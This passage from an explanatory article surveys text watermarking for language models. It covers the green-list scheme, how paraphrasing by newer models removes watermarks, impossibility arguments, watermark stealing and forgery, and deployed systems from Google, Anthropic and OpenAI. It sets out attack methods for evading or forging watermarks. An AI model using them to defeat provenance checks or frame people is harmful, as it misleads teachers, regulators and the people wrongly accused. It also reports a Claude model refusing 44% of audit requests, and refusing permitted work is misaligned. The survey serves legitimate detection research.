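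Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the watermark with retrieval, DetectGPT and RADAR, a classifier trained to recognise machine text even after paraphrasing. The texts were 1,000 tokens long before rewriting. Retrieval matched or beat the watermark on paraphrases by both GPT-3.5 and Dipper, and RADAR did well on those by GPT-3.5. The watermark beat both retrieval and RADAR in the copy-paste test, especially when only a tenth of the document was watermarked and the researchers used WinMax, which searches for the highest-scoring span. DetectGPT did much worse than the others throughout.

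Retrieval loses accuracy in the copy-paste test because it compares the whole document with stored outputs, and the document becomes less similar to its source as the surrounding text grows. RADAR's score also depends on the surrounding text, while WinMax can score the marked part without the rest. A retrieval system that searched for each paragraph separately might lose less accuracy, but the follow-up did not test one.

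The comparison was somewhat uneven. RADAR accepts only 512 tokens, so it processed about half of the longest documents. For retrieval and DetectGPT, the researchers pasted the passages into machine text written for the same prompt rather than into human text. They thought this probably made the task too easy for retrieval, which would strengthen the watermark's advantage. They were also unsure why DetectGPT did so badly on text from Llama.

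Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that watermarking was the most reliable method they studied, mainly because it performed steadily better as texts got longer. This seems right for marked passages in longer documents. For fully paraphrased texts, their own results favour retrieval, provided the company is willing to store its model's outputs.

### Tests with newer models

Tests from 2026 suggest that the watermark still survives scattered edits but often does not survive a rewrite by a current model. *ByteMark* (2026) tested text from three models after randomly deleting 15% of the words and, separately, after inserting random tokens amounting to 15% of the text. The AUC for the green-list watermark stayed above 0.95 in both cases, though according to the paper this does not guarantee a high detection rate at the original threshold.

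In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LeftHash and SelfHash, the two schemes from the follow-up, on answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They first replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and other eligible words with likely substitutes. Given enough tokens, the detectors still caught over 85% of the watermarked texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

They then had GPT-3.5 and a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, paraphrase the answers, using the same instruction as the follow-up. Neither scheme remained reliably detectable. Even with GPT-3.5, the AUC was lower than Kirchenbauer and colleagues had reported. A likely reason is that the marked text came from a chat model giving simple explanations, which usually leaves less room for a watermark than a plain model continuing a news article does. Summarising can't explain the difference, because the rewrites were slightly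 longer than the originals.

Luan and colleagues also tested their own version of the green-list watermark, which lets an outsider check a text without showing it to the company that holds the key. After either model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector caught fewer than 10% of them at the same nominal rate. More of the watermark survived with a context width of 1 than with a width of 2, and almost none survived with a width of 4, as expected, since wide contexts are brittle.

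SelfHash was designed to avoid much of this fragility, but it flagged human text too often. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it wrongly flagged 136 of a million human texts, while LeftHash flagged 10. An operator would need to raise the threshold to correct this, losing some of SelfHash's advantage on rewritten text.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) shows the difference between AUC and detection rate especially clearly. It tests three watermarks for diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text in an order other than left to right. Two of the watermarks are adapted from the green-list idea, and the third relies on the order in which the tokens are filled in. After Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased the responses, the two green-list versions had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75, but at a 1% false positive rate,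 the detectors for the three watermarks caught only 2.2% to 8.5% of the responses.

A large collection can still contain evidence of the watermark when most of its documents would individually go undetected. In *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, Kuancheng Ye (2026) estimated what share of a collection came from a watermarked model. Each collection had 2,000 documents, of which 20% were originally watermarked, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and h = 3. After random edits of varying severity, the 95% confidence lower bound on that share was 14% for OPT-1.3B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. After a small chat model had paraphrased the watermarked documents, the bounds fell to 4% and 2%.

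## How other researchers and AI companies responded

The 2023 paper won one of six outstanding paper awards at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), from a shortlist of 32. The committee called the method "simple and novel" and thought it could have a significant impact, according to ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards*. Researchers now often compare new watermarks with the green list, as in *ByteMark* and *VOW* (both 2026). In *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) say that watermarks that adjust the logits are widely used, but that earlier analyses give operators little guidance on choosing the settings.

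### Can paraphrasing always remove the watermark?

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues argued that rewriting would defeat watermarks. They took watermarked passages of about 300 tokens and had another model paraphrase them up to five times, each time starting from the previous version. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.3% of the watermarked passages before paraphrasing and as few as 9.7% after. Detection by Krishna and colleagues' retrieval method fell from 100% to below 60%.

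Sadasivan and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight, which seems a little generous for Dipper, one of their two main paraphrasers. After five rounds with Dipper, human raters thought that 61% of the passages preserved the content well, compared with 80% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The 9.7% is still well above the 1% expected by chance, so some of the watermark survived. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a detector would need about 15 such passages, or 4,500 tokens, from each writer to catch 95% of them at the same false positive rate.

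The paper also contains a theoretical argument. Let d be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For any detector,

AUC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2.

With d = 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues expect d to shrink as models get better at imitating people. An ideal paraphraser would also make d zero for watermarked text, because its output would depend only on the meaning of a passage, not on who or what wrote it.

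Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied in their follow-up that nobody had shown that such a paraphraser exists. They also pointed out that a detector that uses the watermarking rule can find a watermark even in text that reads exactly like a person's. Suppose a passage contains 100 places where two words are equally natural, and a secret key determines which one is used each time. A reader would notice nothing, but someone with the key would find that all 100 choices match it. A human writer would produce that result by chance once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

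In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues pointed out that a small distance d between two sources becomes easier to detect as the detector gets more text. At d = 0.1, 1,000 independent passages from the same source are enough for an AUC above 0.99. The amount of text needed grows roughly as 1/d², much as the follow-up's length formula implies for a small excess of green tokens. But if d is zero, no amount of text helps, so this result does not answer the argument about an ideal paraphraser.

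In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue from different premises that an attacker can eventually remove the watermark without ruining the response. They assume that the attacker can tell whether a response is still good, and can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good. They also assume that enough such changes can lead from any good response to almost any other, including ones without the watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues object that this attack preserves quality but not necessarily meaning. That matters less to a student who just needs a good essay than to someone who wants to keep a particular text's meaning.

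In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the assumptions behind this impossibility result plausible and concludes that no text watermark will be foolproof. He designed one of the first such watermarks while working at OpenAI in 2022.

The follow-up's point about known rules still holds, but it also relied on paraphrasers being weak, and Luan and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 Luna showed that this assumption is outdated. Current paraphrasers are probably still not ideal, since Kuancheng Ye found traces of the watermark in large collections of paraphrased documents, but a paraphraser does not have to be ideal to protect a single essay from detection.

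### Forged watermarks

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that outsiders can learn enough about a green-list rule to remove the watermark, or to forge it in text the model didn't write. A forger could get an innocent person accused of cheating, or make offensive text look as if it came from a particular company's model. A low false positive rate doesn't protect against forgery, because it covers only accidental matches.

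### Other ways to watermark text

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues simplified the green-list rule in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) by using one fixed green list for the whole text. Changing a token then affects only that token's colour, not the next one's. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token text made with the hard rule, an attacker who doesn't have the rule must now replace about 87% of the tokens, up from about 64%. But the model favours the same words everywhere, which makes the list easier to work out. Human texts that use many of those words can also cause false alarms.

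Other schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace the random numbers used to sample from them. In Aaronson's scheme, usually called Gumbel-max, the program uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives a token the probability p, the program computes r^(1/p) and chooses the token with the highest result. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly its original probability.

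The detector recomputes r for each token and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages 1.5 where two tokens were equally likely, and stays at 1 where only one token was possible. So this watermark, like the green list, is weak in predictable text. Another disadvantage is that the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time, since the key and the context determine each token.

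Christ, Gunn and Zamir strengthened the guarantee in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). In their scheme, no efficient program without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked output, even after many queries. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues took the random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of hashing the preceding tokens. Their detector finds the best alignment between the text and the sequence, so it can tolerate inserted and deleted words.

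Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score, typically 0 or 1, for each round. In each round it compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance. If a context has occurred before, the program samples without the watermark to limit the effect of repetition.

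The table compares these rules in two simple cases, each with only two possible tokens. The middle column assumes the tokens are equally likely and the key favours one of them. The last column assumes they start at 1% and 99%, and gives the less likely token's resulting probability, averaged over all keys.

| Scheme | Favoured one of two equally likely tokens | Token that originally had 1% |
|---|---|---|
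| Green list, γ = 0.5, δ = 2 | 88% | 2.3% |
| Gumbel-max | 100% | 1% |
| SynthID-Text, a single round | 75% | 1% |

Of the three schemes, only the green list makes unlikely tokens more common on average. SynthID-Text uses many rounds in practice, so its signal is stronger than the table shows.

Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues compared several watermarking schemes in *Mark My Words* (2023) and rated the green list close to practical. It could mark text from Llama-2-7B-chat with no perceptible loss of quality, could be detected in fewer than 100 tokens, and resisted simple attacks. They argued that requiring marked text to be strictly indistinguishable from unmarked text was too demanding, since schemes that slightly changed the model's probabilities did better overall. Ajith and colleagues and Ye and colleagues reached less favourable verdicts on quality, perhaps because they looked for wrong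 answers rather than worse prose.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (December 2025) tests watermarks that a model adds while rewriting an existing document. A publisher could use this method, for example, to help find out whether someone has trained a model on its books. The simple Gumbel-max scheme beat more recent alternatives under a common sampling method. Most schemes worked well on books but had trouble with code.

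### What AI companies have deployed

OpenAI implemented and tested Aaronson's scheme but did not release it. According to Aaronson, its leaders worried mainly that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor without one. Google put SynthID-Text into its Gemini models but heavily restricted access to the detector.

A European law has since reduced this competitive problem. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. The Australian Computer Society reported that the rule took effect on 2 August 2026 and exempts very short text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. A voluntary code of practice with about 190 signatories explains how companies can comply.

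Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit watermarking to one region. Claude models released on or after 2 August carry the watermark from launch, and Anthropic has since added it to many older ones. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control the output's randomness.

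Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. Detection works poorly on short passages, and the watermark is sparser in factual text and code. A text that Claude only proofread may contain too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, so a positive result can't show whether Claude wrote a text or only heavily edited it. Anthropic gave no detection rates in its announcement.

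The blogger John Gruber doubted that anyone could put a detectable signal into word choices without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that there was never one correct original text, because the model was already choosing at random among many possible ones. This is a good answer for a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities on average, but it would be less convincing for the green list, which changes them.

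Outsiders have found it hard to verify that the watermark is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test for green-list watermarks to Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and found no sign of one, although the test detected SynthID-Text in a small open model. In a redesigned test, the preceding text shifted Fable's word choices but not those of two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. Anthropic later marked these two as well, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size. These results suggest a watermark, but the audit was inconclusive because Fable had refused 44% of the requests in an uneven pattern and an unmarked open model showed an equally large shift.

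OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Business customers using its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world.

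At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Fan Xiaoli (2026) reports the effect of editing in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article based on an interview with Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report. In a test with 400-token texts, the detector caught 92% before editing, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%. This is about the drop one would expect if each changed word spoiled the evidence at roughly three positions.

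textGrain borrows from both families. It splits the vocabulary into groups, much as the green list does, and a key decides which groups to favour at each step. Averaged over all keys, every token keeps its original probability. Li's simplified example is a sentence about the weather that could equally well continue with "warm" or "cold". Half the keys give "warm" a 70% chance, and the other half give it 30%. An entropy budget limits how much of the model's freedom the key may use up. In this example, the key uses about 12% of the entropy, whereas Gumbel-max would use all of it. The model can therefore still give different answers to the same prompt.

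This freedom may make the watermark harder to find after editing. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) calculated how much of a watermark must survive for any detector to find it in a very long text. The required share is about the same for textGrain and Gumbel-max where the model has plenty of choice, but higher for textGrain in predictable text. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely token always has a probability of about 97.5%, about 6% of the Gumbel-max watermark would have to survive, compared with 40% for textGrain in its basic form, ignoring constant factors. They also show that the entropy budget itself is not the cause, since a different design with the same budget avoids the problem in one example.

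Like the green list, Claude's watermark and textGrain use a key and the preceding text to decide which tokens to favour, and all three are weak in short, predictable or heavily edited text. The main difference is that Claude's watermark and textGrain do not add a fixed bonus to the logits, so they do not change the model's average word choices. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026) also describes a Gumbel-max scheme that preserves the model's probabilities. Paraphrasing results for green-list watermarks therefore suggest what to expect of the commercial systems, but the exact detection rates do not carry over.

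Neither company lets the general public check text. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as some businesses that must check their own output. A university could therefore apply to Anthropic for access, but a student contesting a result would probably need someone else to run the test.
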